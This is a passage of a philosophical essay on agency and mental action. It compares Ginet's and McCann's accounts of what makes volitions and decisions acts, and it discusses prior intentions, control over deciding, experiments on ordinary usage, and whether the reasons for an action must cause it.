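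Without questioning Strawson's sincerity, Seli suggests that Strawson's beliefs about agency have shaped his experience, in which case the experience is not independent evidence for those beliefs. He supports this with a 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley. A participant and a confederate of the experimenters jointly moved a cursor around a screen that showed about fifty items. Each time it stopped, the participant rated from 0 to 100 how much she had intended the stop. On some rounds the confederate forced the cursor to stop on a particular item. The participant heard that item's name over headphones thirty, five or one second before the stop, or one second after it. The closer the name came before a forced stop, the more participants rated that stop as intended.

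These ratings came after the event, so they may show only how people judge their own intentions. Seli replies that people probably base graded ratings on a feeling. He also cites a 2014 study by Margaret Lynn and colleagues that included a less direct measure. People tend to perceive the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was, and many psychologists connect this with the sense of agency. This effect was weaker in participants who had read essays against free will. Both experiments concern bodily action, and neither shows that a belief can remove the feeling of agency from someone's thinking altogether. Seli's suggestion about Strawson is therefore possible but not established. If theory can make thinking feel passive, it can presumably also make willing feel actish to philosophers on the other side, such as Ginet, who had been writing about volition for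 years.

Seli holds that mental events fall on a scale. Urges and worries typically feel passive, inner speech and forming images feel fully active, and the results of reasoning come somewhere between. When someone divides 1216 by 8, for example, she sets herself to do it, and partial results come to her until she has 152. Ginet's criterion could still fit this case, even though it sorts simple events only into those that have the quality and those that lack it, because the calculation is a series of events in which some cause others. If her efforts are actish and the results they bring are not, the whole could easily feel half active although no single event in it is half an act.

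Some sceptics look for this feeling in their own experience, find nothing that "the experience of acting" could refer to, and see no reason to think that they are unusual. Bayne says that philosophers rarely defend this position in print, but that he often meets it in conversation. He calls the sceptics' strategy Humean, although Hume himself thought we are conscious at every moment that the body follows the will. Some sceptics also argue from principle. Christine Korsgaard holds that experiencing something involves being passively receptive to it, so there can be no experience of activity as such. Bayne answers that belief is also typically passive, yet we have beliefs about activity. Ginet has a further answer, since on his view Ruth's volition is itself the activity, rather than an experience she receives of some other activity.

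One of Bayne's two replies to the sceptic who finds no such quality is that people may differ. Some have much more vivid mental imagery than others, and the same might be true of the experience of acting. Ginet can accept that the quality is fainter in some people, but not that anyone lacks it altogether. By his criterion, such a person would never perform a simple mental act. Since he holds that every action is or begins with one, she would never have done anything, even introspect.

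So Ginet needs the other reply, that the feeling is there and the sceptic has overlooked it. This has some plausibility, since many writers describe the experience of acting as confined to the margins of consciousness, and people do overlook parts of their own experience, such as the hum of a refrigerator until it stops. But the sceptic has been searching for the actish quality, and Ginet defines it by how things seem to her. He therefore has to explain how it can seem to her as if she makes her volitions occur when, after careful reflection, she denies that it seems that way.

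## McCann's claim that volitions are intentional in themselves

McCann thinks that every decision and every volition is intentional, and that nothing before or outside the act makes it so. This mark of action does not obviously depend on how acting feels. A woman who looks for Ginet's actish quality and does not find it can still agree that, when she decided to open the window, she meant to make that decision.

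### Why willing needs a mark

In *Volition and Basic Action* (1974), McCann appealed to volition to stop a regress. An arm can rise, and muscles can tighten, without anyone's doing anything, so for each such event one can ask how the person brought it about. As Duncan reports the argument, willing escapes the regress because it is a kind of thought. The point is probably that Ruth's raising her arm includes an event that could have happened without her agency, the arm's rising, whereas her willing seems to include no such event.

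Calling willing a kind of thought does not fully explain it, because many thoughts, like the song going round in Ruth's head, simply happen to people. Willing must be a kind of thought that cannot happen to someone in this way, which leaves the question of what sets it apart. Many theories make an action intentional by relating it to something earlier, such as the agent's desires and beliefs or an intention she already had. McCann (1986), in *Intrinsic intentionality*, instead looked for the answer in the act itself.

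### Meaning to decide

McCann's main example is deciding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds in *The Works of Agency* that anyone who decides to do something intends to make that very decision, and that this intending is intrinsic to the decision. He denies that it is either part of the content of the intention she forms or a second intention.

When Ruth decides to open the window at the next pause, she forms an intention to open it then. If her deciding were part of the content of that intention, she would intend both to open the window and to decide to open it. While she waited for the pause, she would then be committed to making a decision she had already made. Suppose instead that she had a second intention, to decide to open the window. Someone who intends to decide to open a window seems already to have settled on opening it, which leaves nothing to decide.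 And if she formed the second intention by deciding, one could ask what made that decision intentional. She might have intended only to make up her mind one way or the other, though whether a decision needs a prior intention of that sort is disputed. McCann instead treats her meaning to decide as a feature of the decision itself, as loudness is a feature of a shout.

As evidence, McCann (1997), in *On When the Will is Free*, observes that nobody decides to do something accidentally, inadvertently, or without meaning to decide it. Deciding does seem unusual in this respect, since Ruth could open a window inadvertently by leaning on it, or order coffee by a slip of the tongue when she wanted tea. The observation needs qualifying, because if Ruth decides to apply for a job that, unknown to her, her best friend wants, she has in a sense unwittingly decided to compete with her friend, although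 she did not unwittingly decide to apply.

One can object that nobody commits murder accidentally either, because we call a killing murder only if the killer meant it. This does not show that the killing was intentional in itself. We might likewise reserve the word "decision" for cases when someone means to settle what to do. People do sometimes acquire intentions without deciding anything. At the end of the lecture, Ruth may find that she intends to walk home, never having considered the bus. O'Shaughnessy thinks that deciding is always acquiring an intention and is not an action, although most philosophers who have written about decisions disagree. So the fact that nobody decides inadvertently fits McCann's claim but does not prove it. His argument is stronger as a challenge. Ruth's deciding to open the window differs from her finding that she intends to walk home, and an opponent who thinks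 the difference lies outside the decision has to say where it lies.

McCann also separates meaning to do something from having a reason to do it. His 1997 essay in *Contemporary Action Theory* (Holmström-Hintikka and Tuomela 1997) answers Peter van Inwagen's argument that people seldom have free will, because usually only one course of action has anything to be said for it. McCann replies that he can find no contradiction in someone's deciding on a course for which she has no motive. Her decision could not be rational, but it would still be intentional, because a decision does not need a motive to be intentional.

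### Two senses of "intentional"

In everyday English, someone does a thing intentionally if she does it on purpose. In the philosophy of mind, a state is intentional if it is about something. Ruth's belief that the room is stuffy is about the room, but she does not believe it on purpose. She pushes at the window on purpose, and her intention is about something, but the pushing itself is not. Her decision is intentional in both senses, since it is about opening the window and she makes it on purpose.

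McCann uses "intentionality" in the everyday sense of being done on purpose. His phrase "intrinsic intentionality" can mislead, because John Searle and others use it for the aboutness that a mental state has in its own right, unlike a written word, which gets its meaning from the people who use it.

McCann relies on aboutness elsewhere. Duncan explains that for McCann, Booth's reason for deciding to kill Lincoln was the content of his desire, which one could put as "would that I kill Lincoln", and not his state of desiring it. McCann also holds that people can choose only what has already come to mind, so a completely blind choice seems impossible. A decision therefore has to be about something.

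The two senses usually have a simple connection. Ruth means to push at the window because she has an intention about pushing at it. McCann denies this connection for decisions. He holds that Ruth means to make her decision but has no intention about making it. This is the most puzzling part of his view, because it is hard to say what meaning to do something is, if not having an intention about it.

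### Spontaneity

Something can happen as a person meant it to without being something she does. Ruth may lie down meaning to fall asleep and then fall asleep as she meant to, but falling asleep is still something that happens to her. This may be why McCann finds two aspects in every basic act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that each such act is intrinsically intentional and is also a spontaneous, creative undertaking by the agent.

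McCann claims that spontaneity has a "sui generis character", meaning that it can't be reduced to anything else. It is different from impulsiveness. If Ruth took a month and several lists to decide on a job, her decision would be just as spontaneous in McCann's sense as her brushing away the fly. Nor can "spontaneous" simply mean uncaused. Perhaps nothing causes a radioactive atom to decay when it does, but the atom has not undertaken anything. Because McCann thinks spontaneity is irreducible, he doesn't define it, and critics complain that he has left it unexplained.

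McCann thinks spontaneity extends widely, as his response to one of van Inwagen's examples shows. Nightingale, a character in C. P. Snow's novel *The Masters*, longs to become a member of the Royal Society. Van Inwagen imagines him on election day, biting his fingernails beside the telephone. When it rings, he lunges for it and shouts his name into the receiver. Van Inwagen thinks that Nightingale, in his state of mind, could not have let it ring. McCann is prepared to treat this as a rare case of compulsion, but he suggests that even a compelled agent need not be passive, because she still takes an active step when she goes from considering an option to adopting it. A very powerful motive may only make her lose sight of the value of every other option.

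At the end of the essay, McCann goes further and says he suspects that if people have the kind of free will that determinism would rule out, it is because something intrinsic to the operations of the will prevents anything from causing them. This would be surprising for an intrinsic property. One cannot tell from the redness of a burn, for example, whether the sun or a lamp caused it. If spontaneity rules out causes, McCann needs the stronger claim that an event with this intrinsic nature could not have had a cause. He may be right, but one could hardly establish this by attending to the act itself.

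### How a volition carries out an intention

Ruth's decision gave her an intention, and ten minutes later her volition carried it out. McCann, unlike a causal theorist, thinks that the decision did not cause the intention and the intention did not cause the push. According to Duncan, McCann's reason is that we do not use causal terms when we talk about forming an intention, or about how what a person willed relates to what she intended.

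McCann treats the intention as the content of the decision, an idea he returned to in a later book about God, *Creation and the Sovereignty of God*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks the world is related to God's creative activity as an intention is related to the decision that forms it. The reviewer compares this with an author making up a story, where the plot is what she makes up and not a further event that her making it up causes. This account is plausible for the moment of decision. But Ruth's decision is over in a moment, and she still has the intention ten minutes later. Something must have preserved it, presumably her memory, and it is hard to see how memory could do this without causation.

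A person can have an intention without acting on it. Ruth could keep her intention and let the pause go by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits McCann with the related point that someone may have an intention about what she is doing and still fail to carry it out. When Ruth does carry out her intention, she wills the push as a way of doing what she intended. The volition is about pushing now, whereas the intention was about opening the window at the next pause.

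The volition also has to settle things that the intention left open. McCann points out that everyday plans and habits can only be schematic. A driver on her usual route to work must still settle whether to slow down for a slippery curve, and whether to move into the exit lane before or after a truck passes. Someone who always answers her telephone must still break off grading papers when it rings. People do not usually make a separate decision about such things. McCann holds that in these cases volition alone can form the intention. If so, when Ruth brushes the fly from her notes, her willing both gives her an intention to brush it away and carries that intention out.

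This helps to explain why McCann and Ginet disagree about the woman who is sure that her arm is paralysed and tries to exert it anyway. Ginet says that she wills the exertion without intending it. On McCann's view, willing an exertion brings an intention with it, so she must intend it. McCann has independent reasons for accepting this, although it sounds strange given that she is certain she cannot do it. In Duncan's illustration, Booth believes that Lincoln's guards are too good for him to succeed, but he tries anyway and shoots Lincoln. Surely he shot Lincoln intentionally. McCann (1998) suggests that a person's intentions need not be consistent with one another or with her beliefs about whether she will succeed. Booth's case supports McCann only in part, because someone who thinks she will probably fail can still hope to succeed, and the woman with the paralysed arm has no such hope.

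### What kind of property it is

McCann says that a decision is by nature something the person making it means to be doing. This intrinsic intentionality could be a felt character, the attitude involved in deciding, or a primitive feature of acts that cannot be analyzed further.

There is little evidence that McCann has a felt character in mind. He doubts that compulsion changes the phenomenology of deciding, and he then insists that deciding is something people do and not something that happens to them. But he mentions phenomenology as part of the basis for people's claims about freedom. That makes it evidence that they are acting, which is less than Ginet claims for the actish quality. McCann also counts answering the telephone while grading papers as a choice, though he says it may pass so quickly that it "barely enters my reflective awareness" and may later be as hard to remember as automatic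 driving. One could defend the felt reading, because people have experiences they do not reflect on and McCann thinks it incredible that we should be unaware of our options in such a case, but he probably does not mean a distinctive feeling.

The attitude reading starts from the difference between what a mental state is about and how its subject is related to it. Ruth can want to open the window, dread opening it or decide to open it, and the content is the same each time. McCann says that the mark is not part of the intention's content, so it might lie in the attitude. To decide on something is to commit oneself to doing it, and meaning to commit oneself could be part of committing oneself. Similarly, when Ruth asserts that it is raining, she puts this forward as true, although what she asserts concerns only the weather. This reading fits well with McCann's description of intending as a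 practical commitment and of willing as a kind of thought, and an attitude need not be felt.

It is harder to see how the attitude could be intrinsic. On a common view, a state is a belief rather than a hope because of its role, meaning what tends to produce it and what it leads the person to do. If deciding were like this, whether an event was a decision would depend on its causes and effects, and McCann would have accepted much of what he set out to deny. He needs deciding to be an attitude that an event can involve regardless of its role.

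That makes the primitive reading attractive. According to McCann, people always make decisions intentionally because decisions are by nature an exercise of the will. Being intentional thus seems to follow from being an exercise of the will. He explicitly claims that spontaneity is irreducible, and if spontaneity and intentionality are aspects of a single act, it is natural to infer that intentionality is irreducible too. The fact that a primitive feature cannot be analysed further does not settle whether it requires experience. But if the feature does not consist in an act's causes or effects, it is unclear how anyone could recognise it except by acting and being aware that she was acting.

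McCann's remarks probably fit best with a combination of the last two readings. On this view, to decide or to will is to take a certain attitude towards a possible action, and the attitude's active character is primitive. People can know through experience that they act, but that experience is not what makes them agents.

### If aboutness rests on experience

Experience might still be necessary for a different reason. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that mental states are about things because of what it is like to have them. They reject the separation of feeling from aboutness that many philosophers have maintained. Kriegel thinks most theories of the past half-century approximate a picture on which one group of mental states, plausibly including pains, is always felt and only occasionally about anything. Thoughts are naturally seen as always about something and only occasionally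 felt. Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, argues that thinking is a kind of experience, with a phenomenal character unlike that of any sensation. For him, particular thought contents are varieties of this character, much as scarlet and crimson are varieties of red.

If Pitt is right, McCann's decisions require experience even if his mark is not a feeling. To decide is always to decide on something, and on Pitt's view Ruth could not think of opening the window without an experience that gives her thought this content. This may not hold for a volition to exert a certain pressure with one's hand, which might involve no concepts and so might not be a thought in Pitt's sense. But Pitt describes his book as part of a wider research programme that makes the same claim about perception, and a supporter of the programme would probably extend the claim to willing.

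This would not turn McCann's mark into a felt one. Pitt's thesis concerns only what it is like to entertain a proposition, and he stresses that it implies nothing about the phenomenology of attitudes. Ruth may idly entertain the thought of opening the window, want to open it, or decide to. Experience would supply what these have in common, and so would be necessary for deciding in the same way that it is for daydreaming, but it would not explain why only the decision is an act.

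The thesis is also controversial. Pitt recalls hearing the philosopher Jerry Fodor call a commitment to an essential link between aboutness and experience "intellectual suicide". The rival theories that Pitt criticises base a thought's content on causal or informational relations, or on biological function, so they would allow a decision to be about something without any experience. But they create another problem for McCann. Ruth's decision might still be intrinsically a decision, but it would not be intrinsically a decision to open a window, because its content would depend on her relations to the world around her. Pitt's view avoids this problem because it makes content depend only on the thinker's experience. McCann could instead concede that content is not intrinsic and insist only that an event's being a decision is. His regress argument seems to require no more than that, since it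 concerns what makes willing an act, not what a person wills.

### McCann's mark and Ginet's

Ginet and McCann both locate the mark of action in the basic act itself, and neither requires the act to have any particular cause. They differ on most other points.

| | Ginet | McCann |
|---|---|---|
| What marks the act | It seems to the subject as if she makes it happen | It is spontaneous, and its subject means to be doing it |
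| Main examples | Volitions, decisions, words said silently, images formed in the mind | Decisions and volitions |
| Must the mark be felt? | Yes, by definition | Probably not |
| Can the act have causes? | Yes, but a free act must be entirely uncaused | He suspects not |
| Can one will an exertion without intending it? | Yes | No |
| Can one analyse the mark further? | He describes it by a metaphor | Not in the case of spontaneity |

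Someone who finds no feeling of agency in her experience is a problem for Ginet, because by his criterion she never acts. McCann can accept her report, since all he requires of her experience is that she meant to decide what she decided, and she will presumably agree that she did. This makes his criterion less vulnerable to disagreements about introspection, but also less helpful in doubtful cases. If someone wonders whether she formed an image or it came to her, Ginet can tell her to attend to how its appearance felt, while McCann can only ask whether she meant to form it. Her answer will not settle the matter if she meant to form the image and it then came of its own accord, as Strawson says his images do.

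Ginet's mark applies to silently saying "Shucks!" without requiring any further act. McCann might treat the silent word the same way, as something its subject means to be saying in saying it. Or he might treat it as the effect of a volition, like the movement of an arm. The second option seems more natural, since he made volition the one basic act needed to explain how any other action is possible. But the volition would then have to be about the word, and if that already involves thinking the word, the volition may have nothing left to bring about.

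Neither mark would help someone who did not already know what acting is. Ginet describes his with the words "as if she makes it happen", and McCann describes his as meaning to be doing something, so both descriptions use the idea of doing. Ginet can reply that his words only direct people to a quality they know from their own experience, as one might describe a smell. If McCann's mark is not a feeling, he cannot give this reply and has to rely on people's ordinary grasp of what it is to mean to do something. People learn this mostly from cases like opening windows, where the intention and the action are distinct.

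## Whether a volition needs a prior intention or reason to cause it

When Ruth pushes at the window, she already intends to open it, and most people would say that this is why her pushing is intentional. Many philosophers hold that every intentional action is intentional at least partly because of the content of an intention the agent acquired earlier, which Coffman (2022) calls the General Prior Intention Thesis. If this thesis is true, it applies to decisions too, and McCann is wrong to think decisions are intentional in themselves. Causal theorists make a similar claim about reasons. They hold that Ruth pushes for the sake of fresh air only if her desire for fresh air helps cause her pushing.

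### Intending to decide

McCann thinks that people mean to make exactly the decisions they make. He writes, in a passage quoted in Shepherd's *Deciding as Intentional Action* (2014), that when he decides, "I intend to decide exactly as I do". So if a prior intention made Ruth's decision to open the window intentional, it would have to be an intention to decide to open the window, not just an intention to decide something or other.

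McCann's next premise is that anyone who intends to decide to open a window has already settled on opening it, so the decision would settle nothing. If Ruth acquired that intention by deciding, she would have needed a still earlier intention, and another before that. If she acquired it without deciding, she settled on opening the window without meaning to, which is not what happens when people decide. It is natural to conclude that a decision is intentional because of something in the decision itself.

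The premise that an intention to decide is already a decision has exceptions. Suppose a millionaire will pay Ruth a large sum if, at midnight, she decides to drink a mild poison the following afternoon, whether or not she then drinks it. At lunchtime she may well intend to make that decision at midnight, but she has not yet decided to drink anything. At midnight she may even find that she can't decide to drink the poison, because she knows that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink it. Gregory Kavka invented a similar story to make a different point. Such cases need an unusual incentive, though. Normally Ruth would have no use for an intention to decide to open the window, because she could simply intend to open it. Alfred Mele, who explains the intentionality of decisions differently, has argued for much the same point.

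Mele (2003), in *Deciding*, treats a decision as a momentary act of actively forming an intention. He distinguishes this from passively acquiring an intention, as Ruth does when she finds at the end of the lecture that she intends to walk home. McCann could accept all of this. But according to Shepherd, Mele also holds that a decision is intentional partly because an intention to decide what to do helps cause it. If Ruth comes out of the lecture and sees that it is raining, she may intend to decide between walking and taking the bus. This intention leaves open which she will do, so her decision still has something to settle. It also doesn't have to start a regress, because she may have acquired it passively on seeing the rain, without performing an earlier act whose intentionality needs explaining.

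This answers McCann's argument as it stands, but it doesn't explain why Ruth's decision is intentional as a decision to walk, since deciding to take the bus would have carried out her intention equally well. Heeney (2024) poses a related dilemma in *Deciding Under a Description*. An intention or desire directed at deciding may fail to account for someone's deciding specifically to walk, for a reason she takes to favour walking. If we adjust the attitude to account for this, the view no longer covers people who decide without considering alternatives. For example, Ruth might intend to decide on whichever option has stronger reasons in its favour, but someone who decides to answer the doorbell may have had only one option in mind. Heeney thinks this is a reason to look for something other than such an attitude to explain what makes deciding intentional. That gives McCann some support, although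 this other factor need not be intrinsic to the decision.

### Control over what one decides

Shepherd raises a similar problem about control. Near the end of the fourth game of the 1987 NBA Finals, Magic Johnson had an open shot but decided not to take it, because he was a bit far from the basket and six seconds remained. Four seconds later, and much closer, he made a hook shot. He intended to shoot a hook shot, so he knew what success would look like and could guide his movements accordingly. For actions like this, Shepherd thinks of control as the set of abilities an agent uses to bring her behaviour into line with what she intends.

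But before Johnson decided not to shoot, he intended at most to decide what to do, and that intention could not guide him towards a particular option. Shepherd borrows a comparison from Jenann Ismael, who imagines a walker trying to follow the path that her own footsteps make in the sand. The path cannot guide the walker because it forms wherever she steps.

More specific attitudes do not solve the problem. A desire to decide on what is best cannot guide an agent until she knows what is best. She cannot simply consult her preferences, because deliberating may change them, as when picturing an option makes her notice something new about it. And if people sometimes intentionally decide against their judgement about what is best, control cannot depend on following that judgement.

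One could respond by treating decisions as passive. Strawson calls most of them a "rational reflex", and Wayne Wu is open to the idea that deciding is only the automatic end of deliberation. Shepherd instead defends the common view that decisions are actions. His account of control relies on people's skill in deliberating and on the role of attention in deciding. He points out that a system that called up and recombined thoughts at random could only mind-wander, whereas deliberation has a goal.

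Shepherd also considers whether McCann's view could solve the problem. He finds it unpromising, because if no earlier attitude helps to explain why Ruth intends to decide exactly as she does, it is mysterious how she could control this. McCann could reply that matching a prior intention is a good account of control over hook shots, which can miss, but a decision cannot miss because the agent has no target until she makes it. This seems right, but it rejects one account of control without supplying another. Shepherd's account would not help McCann much either, because an agent exercises her skill in deliberating mostly before she decides, and McCann wants everything that matters to be in the decision. But it isn't obvious how Shepherd's account applies to the person who answers the doorbell without deliberating.

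### Being unsettled

Coffman defends prior intentions more directly. He restricts the general thesis to decisions and calls the result the Decisional Prior Intention Thesis. Mele thinks an intention to decide what to do usually plays a role, but he argues that a certain kind of case counts against the thesis. Coffman replies that the case is impossible. He then argues for an important part of the thesis, that anyone who decides to do something must have, just before deciding, an intention whose content makes it suitable to ground that decision's intentionality. He connects this with the unsettledness about what to do that people feel before a decision.

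The idea is attractive because it is hard to imagine someone deciding a question she was not trying to settle at all. But a person can feel unsettled about a question without intending to settle it now. Suppose Ruth has a job offer and has resolved not to think about it until the weekend. On Thursday, during a lecture, the question comes back to her and she decides to accept. Coffman would have to say either that she acquired an intention to settle the matter an instant earlier, or that she found herself intending to accept and did not really decide. Either is possible, but it is hard to see why anyone would say so without already accepting his thesis.

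Coffman's positive argument also fails to establish the full thesis. An intention could be suitable for making a decision intentional without being what makes it so. McCann could agree that people always intend to make up their minds just before they do, but deny that this prior intention makes their decisions intentional.

McCann's argument is much weaker for volitions than for decisions. Intending to will a push is not yet willing it, so a prior intention would not make Ruth's volition redundant. When the pause in the lecture comes, her intention to open the window seems to explain perfectly well why she means to push. McCann therefore has to rely more on cases without an obvious prior intention, such as her brushing away the fly. A causal theorist will say that she acquired an intention to brush it away a fraction of a second before she moved, and this intention caused her movement. McCann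 holds that the volition gave her the intention. Ruth probably could not tell which view is right, because everything happened too quickly for her to notice the order.

### What ordinary speakers say

McCann and Mele both assume that someone who decides to do something thereby forms an intention to do it. In *Deciding Without Intending* (2020), Nolte, Buckwalter and colleagues tested whether ordinary speakers agree. They started from a story used in a 2016 experiment by the philosopher McGuire. The chairman of a company approves a new program that will increase the company's profits and CO2 emissions. He wants the profits but not the emissions.

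In the first experiment, 209 adults in the United States read the story online and rated two statements on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Agreement that the chairman decided to increase the emissions averaged 5.87 among people who rated it first and 5.43 among people who rated it second. Agreement that he intended to increase them averaged 4.28 and 3.63 respectively. So the same people tended to agree more strongly that he decided to increase the emissions than that he intended to.

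Participants may only have wanted to acknowledge that the chairman had decided something, so Nolte and colleagues varied the question. In the second experiment, participants chose whether it was better to say that he decided to start the program and knew it would cause environmental damage, or that he decided to start it and decided to cause the damage. They made a parallel choice about what he intended. The fifth experiment replaced the chairman's story with five others. In one, Mike takes a scenic road to a work dinner to see the sunset, although he knows this will make him late. The table gives the percentage of participants who said that the agent decided on, or intended, the unwelcome effect.

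| Experiment | Participants | How they answered | Decided | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 104 | Chose the better of two descriptions | 12% | 7% |
| 3 | 106 | Selected every statement that applied | 58% | 13% |
| 4 | 105 | Selected answers about the program and the emissions separately | 41% | 22% |
| 5 | 261 | Answered yes or no about one of five stories | 73% | 48% |

The small difference in the second experiment was not statistically significant in a direct comparison, and Nolte and colleagues describe the results of the fourth as mixed. In the fifth, 79 of the 261 participants attributed a decision without an intention. Nolte and colleagues conclude that, in ordinary usage, deciding to do something does not entail intending to do it. This conclusion seems too confident, given how much the answers depended on the question. "Mike decided to arrive late" could easily be short for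 "Mike decided to do something that he knew would make him late".

The study has little bearing on McCann's main claim. It concerns whether an agent intends the effects he foresees and accepts. McCann claims that an agent intends to make the decision itself, and nobody asked the participants whether the chairman meant to decide, or whether he had intended beforehand to decide. In the fourth experiment, where participants could separate what the chairman chose from its side effect, 98 of the 105 said that he decided to start the program, and the same number said that he intended to. At most, the study suggests that McCann should restrict his claim that deciding forms an intention to what the agent actually settles on. The case of Ruth, who unwittingly decided to compete with her friend for a job, already gave him a reason to do this.

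### Fetching one's glasses

Even if a volition needs no prior intention, a noncausal theorist still has to explain what it is to act for a reason. Davidson used the example of Larry's trip to the barber to argue that only causation can pick out the reason someone acted on. In *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, Fritts describes the challenge as connecting an agent's reasons to what she actually does, not only to what she ought to do.

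Ginet responded with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts. Ruth has left her glasses in her friend Tom's room, where he is asleep. She wants her glasses. She also wants to wake Tom because she would like his company, but she wants not to wake him because she knows he needs sleep. She goes in, believing that this will help satisfy both her desire for the glasses and her desire to wake him. What would make it true that she went in to get her glasses and not to wake Tom?

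Ginet thinks two conditions are enough for a woman's desire for her glasses to explain why she enters a room. She must have had the desire before she went in, and as she goes in, she must remember it and intend her going in to satisfy it or help satisfy it. Her desire to wake Tom does not explain her action if she does not intend her going in to satisfy that desire, even if she expects to wake him. Neither condition requires her desire to cause anything.

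Causal theorists such as Mele reply with a case in which Ruth meets both conditions, but her entry is brought about by her desire to wake Tom, of which she is fully aware, and her desire for the glasses plays no part. They deny that she really goes in for her glasses. This is more convincing if we suppose that Ruth has a spare pair in her bag and would have left the others until morning if Tom had been out. She tells herself that she is going in for her glasses, and she does intend to pick them up, but most people would suspect that she is going in for company.

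Ginet could say that in this version Ruth probably does intend to wake Tom, even if she won't admit it. He would then have to allow that she can be mistaken about her own intentions. We would naturally look for her hidden intention in the causes of her behavior, such as whatever makes her let the door bang. He would still have to say that she acts partly for the sake of the glasses, because she meets his two conditions. The case is therefore a serious problem for him, though not a decisive one, because anyone who already thinks that intention determines which reasons a person acts for will accept this result.

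McCann also thinks that Ginet's conditions are too weak, although he is not a causal theorist. Someone could have an intention of the kind Ginet describes and fail to carry it out. So Ginet needs to explain why Ruth's going in counts as carrying out her intention, rather than as something that merely happens while she has it. The obvious explanation is that the intention causes or guides what she does.

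Another objection is that Ginet's conditions require too much reflection. Ruth has to have an intention about one of her own desires, but surely she could act on her desire for the glasses while intending only to get them. A small child can fetch a toy because she wants it without having any intentions about her wants. Such cases don't refute Ginet, since he offers only sufficient conditions, but his account doesn't cover much of what people do for reasons. He could drop the reference to the desire and require only that Ruth intend to get her glasses by going in. This seems a better account of the ordinary case, but the causal theorist's objection to it is just as strong.

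The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that people can also acquire intentions for reasons. We can ask why Ruth came to intend that her going in satisfy her desire for the glasses, and if Ginet answers with another intention of the same kind, a regress begins. He could say that her desire caused her to acquire the intention passively. But then causation would determine which intention she has, and so which reason she acts on, and Ginet would have conceded most of the causal theorist's view. If Ruth acquired the intention by deciding, Ginet must explain what it is to decide for a reason.

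### Putting the reason into the decision

McCann offers such an account, and Ginet proposed a similar one for decisions in 2008. On McCann's account, Ruth decides for a reason if she is aware of that reason and, in an intrinsically intentional act, forms an intention whose content reflects the goals that the reason presents. She decides to go in because of her glasses only if the intention she forms is to go in to get her glasses. If she had gone in to wake Tom, she would have made a different decision, even though she would have gone through the same door.

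This has some advantages over Ginet's account of the glasses example. Ruth's intention only has to be about her glasses, not about her desire. She also doesn't need a separate intention accompanying her decision, which she might fail to carry out, because her reason is part of what she decides.

Causal theorists will object to this much as they did to Ginet's conditions. They say that if Ruth's desire for the glasses plays no role in producing her decision, she does not decide for that reason, whatever the content of her decision. Intending to act for a reason is not enough to make it one's reason. McCann can agree that intending something often does not make it so, as when someone intends to be generous but isn't. But he may think that deciding on a purpose is different, since adopting a purpose may be all there is to having it. That is plausible for the purpose Ruth will pursue once she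 is in the room, but less so as an account of why she decided to go in.

McCann's account may also lead to a regress. Suppose Ruth decides to go in for her glasses. Presumably she has a reason for this decision, such as wanting to read. On McCann's account, her decision must then be to go in for her glasses for the sake of reading. Presumably she has a reason for deciding that too, so the content of her decision must also include that reason, and so on.

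McCann has two ways to stop this series of reasons. He thinks a person can decide on something for which she has no motive, so he can deny that every decision needs a further reason. If Ruth wants to read for its own sake, the series ends there. He can also say that Ruth may decide to go in for her glasses simply because she wants them, a reason the content of her decision already includes. Both replies seem reasonable, and people's explanations of what they do usually end after a few steps.

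A harder objection to answer is that people often decide for many reasons at once. If Ruth spends a month making lists before she accepts a job, she may decide on the basis of the salary, the colleagues, the length of the journey and a dozen other things. It is implausible that all of these are part of the content of the intention she forms. Mele has made the same objection. McCann might suggest that she decides to take the job "for the reasons on my list". But the list may include things that made no difference to her, such as a pension she wrote down only because a friend told her to. The phrase covers the pension as much as the salary, so it can't pick out the reasons for which she decided. A causal theorist can say that the salary influenced her decision and the pension did not.

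### Why reasons and actions agree

Ginet thinks that people are morally responsible only for actions that nothing causes. If a reason could explain an action only by causing it, people would be responsible only for things they did for no reason, which is absurd. This explains why Ginet needs a noncausal account, but it doesn't support the account against causal theorists, who can avoid the absurd conclusion just as well by denying that responsibility requires uncaused action. Clarke (2010), in *Because She Wanted To*, argued that Ginet's defence of the account up to then had failed to deal with its main problems. In 2016 Ginet responded to Clarke's latest objections and considered whether his condition applies widely enough to cover all the actions for which he thinks people are responsible.

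Not all causal theorists think Ginet has lost this argument. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, grants that the concurrent-intention view, which he finds in both the 2008 and the 2016 papers, gives a plausible answer to Davidson. In his example, Amelie has reason to go to Chicago to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. If she intends to meet Carol by going, that may be enough to make meeting Carol her reason. But Capraru then asks why people so often do what they have reason to do. This is to be expected if desires tend to cause the actions that would satisfy them, but otherwise it looks like an enormous coincidence. Amelie would presumably not have gone to Chicago if she had not wanted to see Carol, and a noncausal theorist has to explain why.

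George Wilson, another noncausal theorist, treats something like this as a fundamental fact about agency. In his view, a person will not even try to perform an action unless she thinks it might promote one of her objectives. Capraru doubts that this is always true, since people sometimes behave absurdly.

Ginet can explain part of the agreement between reasons and actions, because his conditions imply that people can act only on desires they have. But this doesn't explain why people act on their desires as often as they do, instead of acting for no reason. McCann might add that people can choose only what has come to mind, and that desires could cause options to come to mind without causing the choice between them. That would help to explain why Ruth considered going into Tom's room and did not consider reciting the alphabet. It wouldn't explain why people so often choose, from the options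 that come to mind, the one they have most reason to choose. Capraru claims only to have shifted the burden of proof back to noncausal theories, not to have refuted them, and he seems to have succeeded.

He also makes a distinction that suggests a compromise. One can hold that reasons cause actions without holding that causation makes something the reason for which a person acted. Ruth's desire for her glasses could help cause her volition, while her intention makes the glasses her reason and the actish quality makes the volition an act. Then it would be no coincidence that she does what she has reason to do. Ginet already accepts something close to this for unfree actions. According to Capraru, Ginet rejects causal explanation only for free actions, and for the rest he will even entertain the view that causation makes something the agent's reason. It would be odd, though, if different kinds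 of fact made "she went in because she wanted her glasses" true depending on whether Ruth acted freely.

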